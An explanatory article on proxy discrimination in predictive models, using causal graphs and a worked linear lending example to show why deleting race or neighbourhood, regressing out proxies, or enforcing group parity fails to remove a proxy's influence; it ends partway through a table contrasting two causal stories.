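# Proxy discrimination in predictive models and causal methods for removing it

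## Protected attributes, proxies and causal graphs

Proxy discrimination occurs when an organisation uses a statistical model to make decisions about people and a characteristic left out of the model, such as race or sex, still shapes its predictions. This happens because other variables in the data, called proxies, contain information about the characteristic. Deleting the proxies often helps less than one would expect. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have used causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect, to explain why and to build predictors without the problem.

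A lender might remove race from its records before training a model to predict how well applicants will repay, but keep each applicant's neighbourhood and credit history. In a segregated country, neighbourhood reveals a good deal about race; Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, uses "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" as a sample sentence. The lender could delete neighbourhood too, but neighbourhood also affects credit history. If growing up in one part of town makes a person more likely to miss payments, the missed payments remain in the credit file after the neighbourhood column is deleted.

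Rules of this sort already bar US credit bureaus from using race, income or address in a score. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. They found that the average score in 2020, on a scale from 300 to 850, was 719 for White people and 621 for Black people. They also studied children whose families moved, and estimate that childhood exposure to a place accounts for at least 52% of the differences between hometowns in delinquency (falling 90 days or more behind on a bill). Adult income explains at most a tenth of that effect, and where people live as adults seems to matter far less than where they grew up.

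So there is decent evidence that neighbourhood affects credit history, if "neighbourhood" means the one an applicant grew up in. But the 52% concerns gaps between places, so it is not the share of the racial gap that places explain.

Five variables describe the lender's situation. A is the protected attribute, here race, on which the decision should not depend. P is the proxy, a variable that carries information about A and that whoever is responsible judges should not influence the prediction. X is any other feature the model uses, here credit history, which A or P may already have shaped. Y is the outcome the lender records and wants to predict, here repayment. R is the predictor, the model's estimate of Y.

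The definition of P depends on a judgement that data cannot supply. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) formally define a proxy as a consequence of A that the analyst chooses to label as one. In practice, they mean an observable, clearly defined variable that correlates strongly with A, such as a name, visual features or the languages a family speaks at home. An analyst who thinks that a consequence of A is fair grounds for a decision can instead label it a "resolving variable".

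### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram of assumptions about how the data arose. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first variable directly causes the second. The graph has no loops, so following the arrows forward never leads back to the starting variable. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and the variables reachable from it by following arrows forward are its descendants. In the lender's graph, arrows run from race to neighbourhood, from race to credit history, and from neighbourhood to credit history, so neighbourhood and credit history are both descendants of race.

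Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables are in the diagram, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). In Bakker and colleagues' data, the most common delinquencies are unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills. An analyst who added a variable for unpaid household bills might well replace the arrow from neighbourhood to credit history with two arrows, one from neighbourhood to unpaid bills and one from unpaid bills to credit history, even though nothing outside the diagram had changed.

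Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph also means assuming that one variable has no direct effect on another, and leaving out a hidden common cause of two variables means assuming that none exists. These are strong assumptions to make about race, housing and debt.

A path is a chain of arrows that joins two variables and passes through no variable twice. If all its arrows point the same way, it is a directed path, and only directed paths carry causal influence. Two directed paths, A → X and A → P → X, lead from race (A) to credit history (X). A variable blocks a directed path if it lies between the path's ends. The neighbourhood (P) therefore blocks A → P → X, and holding it fixed stops race from affecting credit history by that route. No variable can block A → X, because none lies between its ends.

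The correlation between neighbourhood (P) and credit history (X) is harder to interpret because it has two sources. The first is the neighbourhood's effect on a person's credit, along the directed path P → X. The second is race (A), which affects both and so creates the path P ← A → X. This path begins by going backwards along an arrow, so it carries no influence from the neighbourhood, but it still makes P and X move together. A common cause such as A is called a confounder. The correlation alone doesn't show how much comes from the neighbourhood and how much from the confounder.

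The graph also includes the predictor R, which Kilbertus and colleagues draw as a node with no descendants, whose parents are the model's inputs. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, points out that the arrows into R differ from the others. They represent a formula that the lender chooses and can change, while the arrow from neighbourhood to credit history represents a mechanism in the world that the lender must take as given.

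Arrows out of race are the hardest to interpret. Kilbertus is willing to draw arrows between loosely defined things, such as from the health of a country's institutions to its gross domestic product, as long as people more or less agree on what the terms refer to. There is less agreement about what race and gender refer to, and Kilbertus treats the matter as unsettled. On a modest reading, an analyst who draws an arrow A → X from race to credit history assumes that, in a given society, a person's race changes their credit history through some reasonably stable mechanism or set of mechanisms, which the analyst need not specify.

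### Structural equations

A graph shows which variables affect which others, and leaves out how much. Structural equations fill this in. Each variable V has one equation of the form

V = f(parents of V, N)

where N is a noise term, a random quantity that stands for everything else that affects V. The noise terms of different variables are independent of one another. One reads the equation as an instruction: take the values of the parents, draw the noise, work out V. Since the graph has no loops, one can start with the variables that have no parents and go forward until every variable has a value. The equations are in effect a recipe for generating data.

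In a structural equation, the variables on the right of the equals sign cause the variable on the left. Suppose that a person's neighbourhood score equals their score on a protected attribute, such as race, plus noise. The equation can be rearranged algebraically to put the attribute alone on the left, but the rearranged version is false as a description of causes, because moving house does not change a family's race.

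A full set of equations, together with the distributions of the noise, determines every correlation in the data, but different sets of equations can generate the same data. If two correlated variables are jointly normal, an arrow from the first to the second fits as well as the reverse arrow, however large the sample. The direction has to come from knowledge of the subject, such as the fact that people have a race before they have an address.

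### Observing a value and setting it

A barometer illustrates the difference between observing a value and setting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which falling air pressure makes the mercury in a barometer drop and soon afterwards brings a storm. We can extend the example to a household that keeps the barometer in the hall and whose members take an umbrella if the reading is low or the sky looks dark.

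Many people take umbrellas on mornings when the barometer reads low. Some do so because of the reading, and others because the low pressure that caused it has also darkened the sky. Suppose a child tampers with the barometer so that it reads low on a randomly chosen morning. People who trust the barometer still take umbrellas, but the tampering doesn't change the weather, so fewer people take them than on an ordinary morning with the same reading.

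Statisticians call the first comparison conditioning, which means selecting the cases in which a variable happened to have a certain value. The tampering is an intervention, usually written do(P = p), which means that someone sets P to the value p from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced this notation. So the chance of an umbrella given a low reading, Pr(umbrella | reading = low), is higher than the chance when someone sets the reading to low, Pr(umbrella | do(reading = low)).

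The lender's graph has the same shape, with race in the place of air pressure, neighbourhood in the place of the barometer and credit history in the place of the umbrellas. Applicants from two neighbourhoods differ in credit history partly because of what the neighbourhoods did to them. They also differ because the racial make-up of the two places is different and race affects credit by other routes. Conditioning on neighbourhood picks up both. Tschantz describes the gap as one of information: to learn the value of P is also to learn something about every feature associated with P, and an intervention on P cuts off that source. (If one fixes all of a model's inputs at once, Tschantz adds, conditioning and intervening give the same answer for its output. There is nothing left to infer.)

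The intervention do(P = p) removes every arrow into P from the graph and leaves all other arrows in place. In the equations, it replaces P's own equation with P = p. The arrows into P describe how a person's neighbourhood is ordinarily determined. The intervention replaces that process by assigning the neighbourhood from outside, so keeping the arrow from A would treat an assigned neighbourhood as evidence of race.

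The arrows out of P represent a neighbourhood's effects on the people who live in it. These effects occur however people came to live there, and they are what the analyst wants to measure. If the intervention also cut the arrow from neighbourhood to credit history, the analysis would miss any influence that reaches the prediction through credit history, and a lender that had only deleted the neighbourhood column would appear to have removed the neighbourhood's effect. With the outgoing arrows in place, a change in P affects only its descendants. Kilbertus and colleagues base their definition of proxy discrimination on this intervention.

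Kilbertus and colleagues give two reasons for intervening on the neighbourhood and not on race itself. Nobody can assign race in a randomised trial, and it is hard even to say what intervening on race would mean. They illustrate the second difficulty with a pregnant woman whose job application is rejected. Asking what would have happened had she been a man might mean imagining that she had been a man from birth, or that the recruiter took her for a man, and it is unclear what becomes of the pregnancy.

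Experimenters can measure the effect of the name on a job application by randomising it. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) did this and found that applications with typically White-sounding names got considerably more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. The effect of the name is narrower than the effect of race, because it leaves out any discrimination that applicants met earlier in life.

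### A numerical model

A small model with definite numbers makes it possible to compare methods on equal terms. Kilbertus and colleagues supply a linear template, P = α_P·A + N_P and X = α_X·A + βP + N_X, with the coefficients left open. Setting α_P and α_X to 1 and β to 0.5, and adding an equation for the outcome, gives:

- P = A + N_P
- X = A + 0.5P + N_X
- Y = X + 3A + N_Y

A and the three noise terms are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Treating A as a continuous score allows exact calculations, although race is not normally distributed in reality.

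P, the neighbourhood score, equals the person's score on the protected attribute, A, plus everything unrelated to A that affects where people live. X, the credit history, rises by one point for each point of A and by half a point for each point of P, plus noise. Y, the recorded repayment score, rises by one point for each point of X and by three points for each point of A.

Without R, the graph has five arrows: A → P, A → X, P → X, A → Y and X → Y. There is no arrow from P to Y, so the neighbourhood affects repayment only through credit history. A confounds the relationship between P and X, and the one between X and Y. Including R adds an arrow to R from each input the lender gives it.

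The direct arrows out of A are not there only for the sake of the arithmetic. Norfolk County in Massachusetts and DuPage County in Illinois have similar repayment rates among White people who grew up there, Bakker and colleagues report, but among Black people Norfolk's rate is 32 percentage points higher. At least one of the two counties must therefore have a wide racial gap among people from the same place, and the county they share cannot account for it. That is a reason to include A → X. (It also suggests that the effect of a place differs by race, which a linear model with a flat 0.5 for everyone ignores.)

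The arrow A → Y has a more direct parallel. Among people aged 35 to 42 with the same credit score of 650, 61% of Black people fell delinquent in the next four years, against 47% of White people. Race evidently carries information about recorded repayment that the score does not capture. The term 3A stands for whatever produces such a gap, whether wealth, family support or something else missing from the credit file. It does not imply that race itself makes people miss payments. The coefficient is not based on data. It is large so that the consequences of leaving A out are easy to see.

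Two numbers describe how any R performs in this model. The first is the proxy effect per unit of P, which is how much the prediction changes when an intervention raises P by one, including any change that passes through X. For a linear predictor, this effect is the same for every applicant and every starting value of P. The second is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between Y and R, which measures how much accuracy a method loses.

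The best predictor with access to A is X + 3A. Its mean squared error is 1, the variance of N_Y. No predictor can do better, because N_Y is independent of everything the lender could know when predicting.

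## How an excluded attribute still reaches the prediction

Suppose the lender deletes race (A) and retrains the model on neighbourhood (P) and credit history (X). Race and neighbourhood can still shape the prediction through two channels. The first is inference. The remaining inputs correlate with race in the training data, so if race helps to predict repayment, training adjusts their weights to make up for its absence. The second is causal transmission, in which neighbourhood affects people's credit histories before they apply and the model then uses those histories. This would occur even if neighbourhood were unrelated to race.

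### Inference from the remaining inputs

A model that minimises squared error, given enough data and flexibility, predicts for each person the average outcome among people with the same inputs. Write this average as E[Y | X = x], where X for the moment stands for everything the model receives, neighbourhood included. People with identical inputs may differ in race. One can therefore sort them by race, take the average outcome within each race, and weight each average by that race's share of the people with those inputs:

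E[Y | X = x] = Σₐ E[Y | X = x, A = a] · Pr(A = a | X = x)

*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) uses this identity (the "tower property") to explain why an insurer cannot avoid discrimination just by ignoring protected characteristics. The first factor is what a model with access to race would predict for someone of race a. The second is the probability that a person with inputs x is of race a, which works as an implicit guess of race. Fitting a model to the average outcome is enough to bring this guess into the prediction, even though no step computes the probability and the lender may never have recorded anyone's race.

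In a hypothetical example, 90% of White applicants and 70% of Black applicants with a certain credit history repay, wherever they live. In a neighbourhood where applicants with this history are 80% White and 20% Black, a model without race predicts a repayment rate of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86%. Where the proportions are reversed, it predicts 74%. Two people with the same credit history can therefore get predictions 12 percentage points apart because the model uses neighbourhood as a proxy for race, even though where they live doesn't affect their chance of repaying.

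If both groups repaid at 90%, the prediction would be 90% in either neighbourhood. In general, when the expected outcome given X is the same for every value of A, it factors out of the sum, and the remaining probabilities add up to one. The inputs may still reveal A, but inferring A from them doesn't change the prediction.

Lindholm and colleagues construct an extreme case in which two independent rating factors, X₁ and X₂, have correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 with the protected characteristic, so together they account for 82% of its variance. The expected insurance claim is X₁, and X₂ affects only how widely claims scatter around it. The best price is therefore X₁ whether or not the insurer knows the protected characteristic. In Tschantz's terms, X₂ has a lot of proxy capacity, the ability to reveal the protected characteristic, but there is no proxy use, because the price does not depend on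 X₂.

In Bakker and colleagues' credit data, Black people became delinquent more often than White people with the same credit score, so a model that has only the score and some features that correlate with race can use those features to predict delinquency more accurately.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, created such a gap artificially. They used Adult, a dataset drawn from the 1994 US census, in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They relabelled some high-earning women in the training data as low earners, trained a logistic regression without the gender column, and tested it on unaltered records. Before any relabelling, the model correctly identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, with a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap grew to 21 points when they relabelled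 a fifth of the high-earning women, and to 55 when they relabelled all of them.

The same treatment had a much smaller effect in Folktables, a more recent set of census data, where the task was to predict employment and the protected attribute was race. Relabelling every employed person who was not White changed the gap from 5 points to 9, a change within the noise. Ceccon and colleagues explain the difference by how well the other inputs predict the protected attribute. They measure this by training a second classifier to predict the attribute and computing its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for gender in Adult and 0.68 for race in Folktables.

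The two datasets differ in many other ways, so comparing them provides only weak evidence. Ceccon and colleagues also tested the formula more directly by removing inputs from Adult one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with gender. The relabelling had less effect as the AUC fell.

### The numerical model without A

In the numerical model, Y = X + 3A + N_Y. A lender that has only X and P can do no better than X plus three times its best estimate of A. It has two clues to A:

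- P = A + N_P
- X − 0.5P = A + N_X

Each clue is A plus independent noise with variance 1. Before the lender sees either clue, A has mean 0 and variance 1. For normal variables, the best estimate weights all three pieces of information equally, so it is the sum of the two clues divided by three:

E[A | X, P] = (P + X − 0.5P) / 3 = (X + 0.5P) / 3

The best predictor without A is therefore

R = X + 3 × (X + 0.5P) / 3 = 2X + 0.5P

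Without A, the weight on credit history doubles from 1 to 2, and the neighbourhood gains a weight of 0.5 although no arrow runs from P to Y. The estimate of A has an error variance of 1/3. Because A has a coefficient of 3, this error adds 3² × 1/3 = 3 to the mean squared error. The variance of N_Y adds 1, for a total of 4, compared with 1 when the predictor uses A.

The proxy effect is the change in R when we intervene to raise the neighbourhood variable P by one. X rises by 0.5, so R rises by 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. For the predictor that used race, X + 3A, the same intervention raised R by only 0.5, so deleting race tripled the neighbourhood's influence on the prediction.

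Economists call this change in the weights omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a variable that matters, the weight on each remaining variable changes by the missing variable's weight times the remaining variable's weight in a regression predicting the missing one. Here A has a weight of 3, and the regression predicting A gives X a weight of 1/3 and P a weight of 1/6. The new weight on X is 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2, and the new weight on P is 0 + 3 × 1/6 = 0.5.

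"Bias" here means that the weights no longer match the causal coefficients. As predictions they are the best available, and a lender that cares only about accuracy will want them. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, saw in this a practical problem for anti-discrimination rules, which often forbid race, gender and age but leave zip codes and credit scores open to dispute. (Their "proxy effects" are what such variables pick up from the omitted characteristics. The proxy effect of 1.5 above is broader, since it also includes transmission.)

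For people with a given value of A, the estimate averages only two-thirds of that value, so the prediction is off by an average of one point of Y for each point of A. Leaving race out therefore favours people with A = −1, who repay one point less on average than the model predicts, and disadvantages people with A = 1, who repay one point more.

Errors of this kind occur in real lending. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 79,000 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men earned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs, without race or gender. It underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women.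 Adding race and gender corrected both errors, though the researchers say a lender that did so would break US fair lending law.

An ideal model whose inputs fully revealed borrowers' race and gender would not make these errors, so the platform's inputs evidently do not fully reveal race and gender. It is harder to tell how much they reveal, because the platform had to estimate these attributes from borrowers' names.

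### Causal transmission

The proxy effect of 1.5 splits between the two channels. When an intervention raises P by one, X rises by 0.5, so the clue P rises by one and the clue X − 0.5P does not change. The estimate of A therefore rises by 1/3, which raises the prediction by 1. This part of the effect comes from a mistaken inference, since the intervention changed the evidence about the applicant's race without changing the race itself.

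The remaining 0.5 is transmission. The applicant's credit history has improved by half a point, and in this model actual repayment improves with it. An accurate model with access to race would also show this part.

Removing one arrow at a time isolates each channel:

| Version of the model | Best predictor without A | Proxy effect |
|---|---|---|
| All five arrows | 2X + 0.5P | 1.5 |
| No arrow from A to Y | X | 0.5 |
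| No arrow from P to X | 2X + P | 1 |

Without the arrow from race to repayment, inferring race does not improve the prediction, and the whole effect of 0.5 is transmission. This predictor is free of proxy discrimination by the standard of Lindholm and colleagues, since credit history contains everything relevant to the outcome. Someone who objects to the neighbourhood influencing the prediction by any route will disagree. Without the arrow from neighbourhood to credit history, none of the neighbourhood's effect passes through credit history, and the whole effect of 1 is inference.

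It is easier to observe how an excluded attribute reaches the prediction in documents written by language models than in credit files, because nobody assigns neighbourhoods at random. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined each of 30 real, anonymous job-seeker profiles with 40 names, male and female, German and Turkish. They had several language models write a German résumé for every combination. Then they deleted the names and contact details, converted gendered job titles to a common form, and trained a simple classifier on the remaining words.

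The classifier recovered the gender of the deleted name with an AUC of 0.90 for résumés by GPT-4o-mini and 0.915 for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both small and now dated models. It relied on a handful of words. The most predictive was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which indicated a woman's name. Under men's names, GPT-4o-mini favoured the gendered alternative, which still indicated a man's name even after conversion to a form covering both sexes.

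Every profile appeared with every name, so a systematic difference in wording must come from the name, and deleting the name didn't remove that difference. For ethnicity, the AUC in the same models was between 0.50 and 0.54, close to chance, so how much a proxy transmits has to be measured case by case. Leininger and colleagues caution that a recoverable gender is a precondition for biased screening, not proof of it. This fits the formula, because an employer's model would use the wording only if gender helped to predict its target.

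### Features that reveal the attribute together

In the numerical model, neighbourhood alone accounts for 50% of the variance in race (A), credit history alone for 64%, and the two together for 67%. Credit history predicts race better than neighbourhood does, although nobody labelled it a proxy. This is one reason why deleting neighbourhood as well as race would still leave race predictable from the remaining data. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst use the term "redundant encodings" for cases where other data already encode membership of the protected group, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) adopts the term.

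A model can largely recover an excluded attribute A from features that are each only weakly related to it. Suppose A has variance 1 and each feature equals A plus independent noise with variance 9. A single feature then accounts for 10% of the variance in A, which few reviewers would worry about. Nine features together account for 50%, and 81 account for 90%, because averaging them cancels much of the noise but preserves A. Lenders' datasets can easily have that many columns, although real features overlap, so each adds less than in this example.

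In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured this accumulation in synthetic résumés for jobs in Singapore. They added lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to résumés without names, then had the language model Gemini 3 Flash classify each candidate's gender. They scored the results by F1, which penalises both missed members of a group and false assignments to it. A perfect score is 1. The score was 0.47 with languages alone, and rose to 0.77, 0.86 and 0.98 as activities, volunteering and hobbies were added in turn. For ethnicity, languages alone were enough to raise the score from 0.13 to about 0.97.

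These scores are probably higher than real résumés would give. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women. Human volunteers who saw all the details did about as well as the model.

A linear model cannot detect some combinations of features that reveal race. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each "yes" for half the people in each of two racial groups. In one group a person's two answers always match, and in the other they always differ. Neither feature correlates with race, so a linear regression that predicts race from them gives both a weight of zero. A decision tree that splits the data on one feature and then on the other separates the groups perfectly. If the groups also repay loans at different rates, a tree trained to predict repayment can learn the same splits without any record of race.

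A single feature can also contain information about group membership that a linear model misses. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, simulated 10,000 records in which 20% of people belonged to a protected group, concentrated in a narrow band of one feature's values. In the strongest version, 91% of the records in one of ten slices of the feature's values belonged to the group, although the feature's overall correlation with membership was 0.02. A flexible model can split on that band, but a reviewer who checks only correlations will judge the feature harmless.

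Still, a flexible model may predict better without inferring race. In *Predictably Unequal?*, a study of default on US mortgages, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways a model can improve. It may capture the true relationship between the permitted inputs and default more closely, or it may "triangulate" the excluded characteristic from those inputs. Greater accuracy alone doesn't show which has happened.

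Ordinary inputs reveal much more about an excluded attribute in some datasets than in others. The AUC of 0.93 for gender in Adult is less surprising given that the "Relationship" column includes the values "Husband" and "Wife", both of which Sharma's test flags. Ceccon and colleagues found an AUC of 0.79 for predicting whether German loan applicants were over 25, and 0.69 for predicting race in Compas, a set of US criminal records. The highest figure came from chest X-rays, where a neural network distinguished male from female patients with an AUC of 0.998.

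## Why deletion, regression and group balance do not remove the proxy's effect

Neighbourhood (P) can still affect a lender's predictions after the lender deletes race (A). In the numerical model, deleting neighbourhood as well helps only a little. US credit bureaus are already in this position because they are not allowed to use race or address.

### Deleting the proxy

With both variables gone, the lender has only credit history (X). X has a variance of 3.5 and a covariance of 1.5 with race, so the best estimate of A is 1.5X/3.5, or 3X/7. The best predictor of repayment is

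R = X + 3 × (3/7)X = (16/7)X ≈ 2.29X

An intervention that raises P by one raises X by 0.5, so the proxy effect is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.14, down from 1.5 when the lender had deleted only race. The mean squared error rises from 4 to 4.21.

Deleting P removed the model's direct weight of 0.5 on neighbourhood. But credit history is now the only clue to race, so retraining raised its weight from 2 to 2.29, and more of the neighbourhood's influence passes through it. Neighbourhood still has an effect of 1.14, of which 0.5 matches a real improvement in repayment and 0.64 is a mistaken inference about race. In the predictor that used race, the effect was only the 0.5 that matches repayment.

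Deletion does work in some graphs. Unawareness means only leaving the proxy out of the model's inputs. Proposition 1 of Kilbertus and colleagues states that unawareness avoids proxy discrimination if no directed path runs from the proxy P to any feature. The proof is that a predictor without P among its inputs is a function of the features alone. Since no directed path leads from P to any feature, setting P to a new value changes none of them and so cannot change the prediction.

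The proposition rules out influence from the neighbourhood, but not correlation with it. If the arrow from neighbourhood to credit history is removed from the numerical model, the best predictor from X alone is 2.5X, with a proxy effect of exactly zero and an error of 5.5. People with higher neighbourhood scores still get higher predictions, by an average of 1.25 points for each point of P, because race affects both neighbourhood and credit history.

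Deleting a proxy removes its effect only if the proxy did not affect the other inputs, and this condition is harder to meet than it looks. An applicant's name may well have shaped their employment history, since Bertrand and Mullainathan found that names affect callbacks, and callbacks lead to jobs. When language models wrote German résumés, the name directly changed the wording, and deleting the name left that wording in place.

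The lender could go further and delete every feature that the neighbourhood affects. In the numerical model this leaves no inputs, so its best prediction is the average repayment for everyone, with an error of 22.5.

### Regressing out the proxy

Another approach keeps credit history, X, but tries to remove the influence of the neighbourhood score, P. The lender predicts X from P and replaces X with the residual, X − E[X | P], where E[X | P] is the average credit history among people with neighbourhood score P. Researchers in many fields "regress out" unwanted variables in this way.

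The regression slope of credit history X on neighbourhood score P is 1.0, although P's causal effect on X is only 0.5. The other 0.5 comes from race, A. People whose P is one point higher have, on average, an A that is half a point higher, and each point of A directly adds one point to X. The slope combines both effects, so the lender subtracts P when it should subtract 0.5P.

The best predictor based on the cleaned feature is 2(X − P). When an intervention raises P by one, X rises by 0.5 and X − P falls by 0.5, so the prediction falls by 1. The correction overshoots, so someone who repays better because they grew up in a better neighbourhood gets a lower prediction for having grown up there. The error is 16.5, about four times what it was after simple deletion.

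R and P are now statistically independent, so the average prediction is the same in every neighbourhood. Each point of P still lowers the prediction by one point, but race raises it by the same amount in the same places, so the two effects cancel in the data. A lender that ran a routine check for correlation between its predictions and neighbourhood would find none and might conclude that it had solved the problem.

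According to Kilbertus and colleagues, the lender should subtract E[X | do(P)], the average credit history if someone assigned people their neighbourhoods. Subtracting E[X | P] gives the same result if every directed path from a cause of P to X passes through P. If the neighbourhood's effect on X is also linear and additive, any predictor built on the residual is free of proxy discrimination, and the lender can learn it from ordinary data.

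In the lender's graph, either A → P or A → X would have to be missing. If A → P were missing, neighbourhood would contain no information about race, so it would not be a proxy. If A → X were missing, race would affect credit history only through neighbourhood. This is possible, but hard to believe given the wide racial gaps in repayment among people who grew up in the same US county.

The lender may also want to remove the effect of the protected attribute, not just the effect of the proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues warn that treating the residual as a fair version of X ignores this difference. Subtracting P removed much of the variation due to race. Credit history alone accounts for 64% of the variance in A, while X − P accounts for 17%, and this drop is the main reason the error rose so much.

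### Balancing predictions across groups

A lender might give up on cleaning its inputs and check the predictions instead, by requiring some statistical relation between R and A. Two criteria of this kind are especially common, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define both:

- *Demographic parity* requires R and A to be independent. If the decision is yes or no, the lender approves the same share of each group.
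- *Equalized odds* requires R and A to be independent among people with the same outcome Y. Of those who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group, and likewise of those who would default.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds because they saw two problems with demographic parity. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by selecting White applicants carefully and approving the same share of Black applicants carelessly, which could easily happen if it has little data on Black borrowers. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ between groups, while equalized odds always allows one, since a prediction R that always equals the outcome Y can't vary among people with the same Y.

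Neither criterion is defined using the proxy, and neither removes the proxy's effect in the numerical model. The table gives the most accurate linear predictor under each condition, with and without race as an input.

| Remedy | Predictor | Proxy effect | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete race | 2X + 0.5P | 1.5 | 4 |
| Delete race and neighbourhood | 2.29X | 1.14 | 4.21 |
| Regress out neighbourhood | 2(X − P) | −1 | 16.5 |
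| Demographic parity, using race | X − 1.5A | 0.5 | 21.25 |
| Demographic parity, not using race | 0.25X − 0.375P | −0.25 | 22.38 |
| Equalized odds, using race | 1.67X + 1.67A | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Equalized odds, not using race | 2.5P | 2.5 | 10 |

Under demographic parity, the lender subtracts 1.5A from credit history X to remove the whole effect of race by both routes. The remainder is independent of race, but it still rises by 0.5 when someone improves the neighbourhood. The predictions are also nearly useless, since their error is close to the 22.5 that results from predicting the same value for everyone.

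In the last row, a lender that doesn't use race and wants a linear predictor with equalized odds has to ignore credit history and predict from neighbourhood alone. This is because, among people with the same recorded repayment, race is correlated with credit history but not with neighbourhood in this model. The correlation with neighbourhood is exactly zero only because of the particular coefficients, but the example still shows that a predictor can satisfy equalized odds while using only the proxy.

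The same can happen with yes-or-no variables. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, imagine a system that decides which teachers to fire. The decision should not depend on whether a teacher's class started the year with low scores. In poor areas, where 80% of classes start low, the system fires 1% of teachers with low-scoring classes and 2% of the rest. In rich areas, where 20% start low, it fires 25% of teachers with low-scoring classes and 6.75% of the rest.

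If half the schools are in each kind of area, the system fires 5.8% of teachers with low-scoring classes and 5.8% of teachers with high-scoring ones, so it satisfies demographic parity. But if every teacher were assigned a low-scoring class, it would fire 13% of them, compared with 4.4% if every teacher were assigned a high-scoring one. Low-scoring classes are concentrated in areas where the system fires few people, which hides the effect of being assigned one.

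### Berkeley and resolving variables

Confounding can hide an effect of a protected attribute, and a group comparison can suggest a direct effect where there may be none. The standard example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, a gap far too large to be chance. When Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined the figures by department in 1975, the apparent bias against women largely disappeared.

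The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* reproduces the figures for the six largest departments, which admitted 45% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants. Just over half of the men applied to the two departments that admitted more than 60% of their applicants, while about 93% of the women applied to the other four, which admitted between 6% and 37%. Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments. When the university weights each department by its total number of applicants, so that men and women are spread across departments in the same way, the rates become 39% for men and 43% for women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

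In a causal graph of the case, sex (A) affects the admission decision (R) both directly and through choice of department (X). Department choice is a *resolving variable* if the analyst accepts sex's influence on it as fair. Kilbertus and colleagues say that a non-resolving variable exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if a directed path leads to it from A without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, the path A → X → R is acceptable, and only a direct arrow from sex to the decision would be a problem.

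Whether to accept department choice depends on a judgement about why women applied where they did, which the admission figures do not show. Bickel and colleagues thought that women's upbringing and education had steered them towards crowded, poorly funded fields, which would make the gap real but not caused by the admissions committees. Some departments may also have had a reputation for treating women badly, or advertised in ways that put women off, in which case the path through department choice would itself carry discrimination.

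Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish two viewpoints on the paths from A to the prediction. An analyst with the benevolent viewpoint labels proxies and allows every path except those that pass through one, while an analyst with the skeptical viewpoint labels resolving variables and is suspicious of every path except those that pass through one.

Under the skeptical viewpoint, the group criteria have causal counterparts. If there are no resolving variables, no directed path may run from A to the prediction R, which resembles demographic parity. If the outcome Y is the only resolving variable, A may influence R only through Y, which resembles equalized odds. But demographic parity and equalized odds restrict only the correlations that result from A's influence on R, whereas the causal versions restrict the influence itself.

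### Two causal graphs with the same data

Kilbertus and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 that no statistical test can, in general, tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Even if one knows the joint distribution of the protected attribute, the outcome and the features, and has already chosen the resolving variables, no criterion based only on that distribution can generally determine whether the most accurate predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. The same is true of the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds.

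The proof reinterprets a pair of scenarios that Hardt and colleagues had devised. They can be told as two stories about a lender:

- In the *income story*, race affects income, and income alone determines whether people repay. The lender scores applicants by income.
- In the *record story*, race affects repayment by some other route, and people who repay tend to have better financial records. The lender scores applicants by their record plus an adjustment for their race.

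Most people would find the income score easier to defend, and Hardt and colleagues say that a score like the one in the record story "seems to be 'profiling'". Yet the two stories can have identical data. W is the income column, F is the financial record, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. In both stories, A is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and Y is 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who don't.

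| | Income story | Record story |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 1 with probability σ(2W) | 1 with probability σ(2A) |
| W | A + 1 plus noise, with probability σ(2A); otherwise A − 1 plus noise | A + F |
| F | W − A | Y plus noise |
| Score R | W | A + F |

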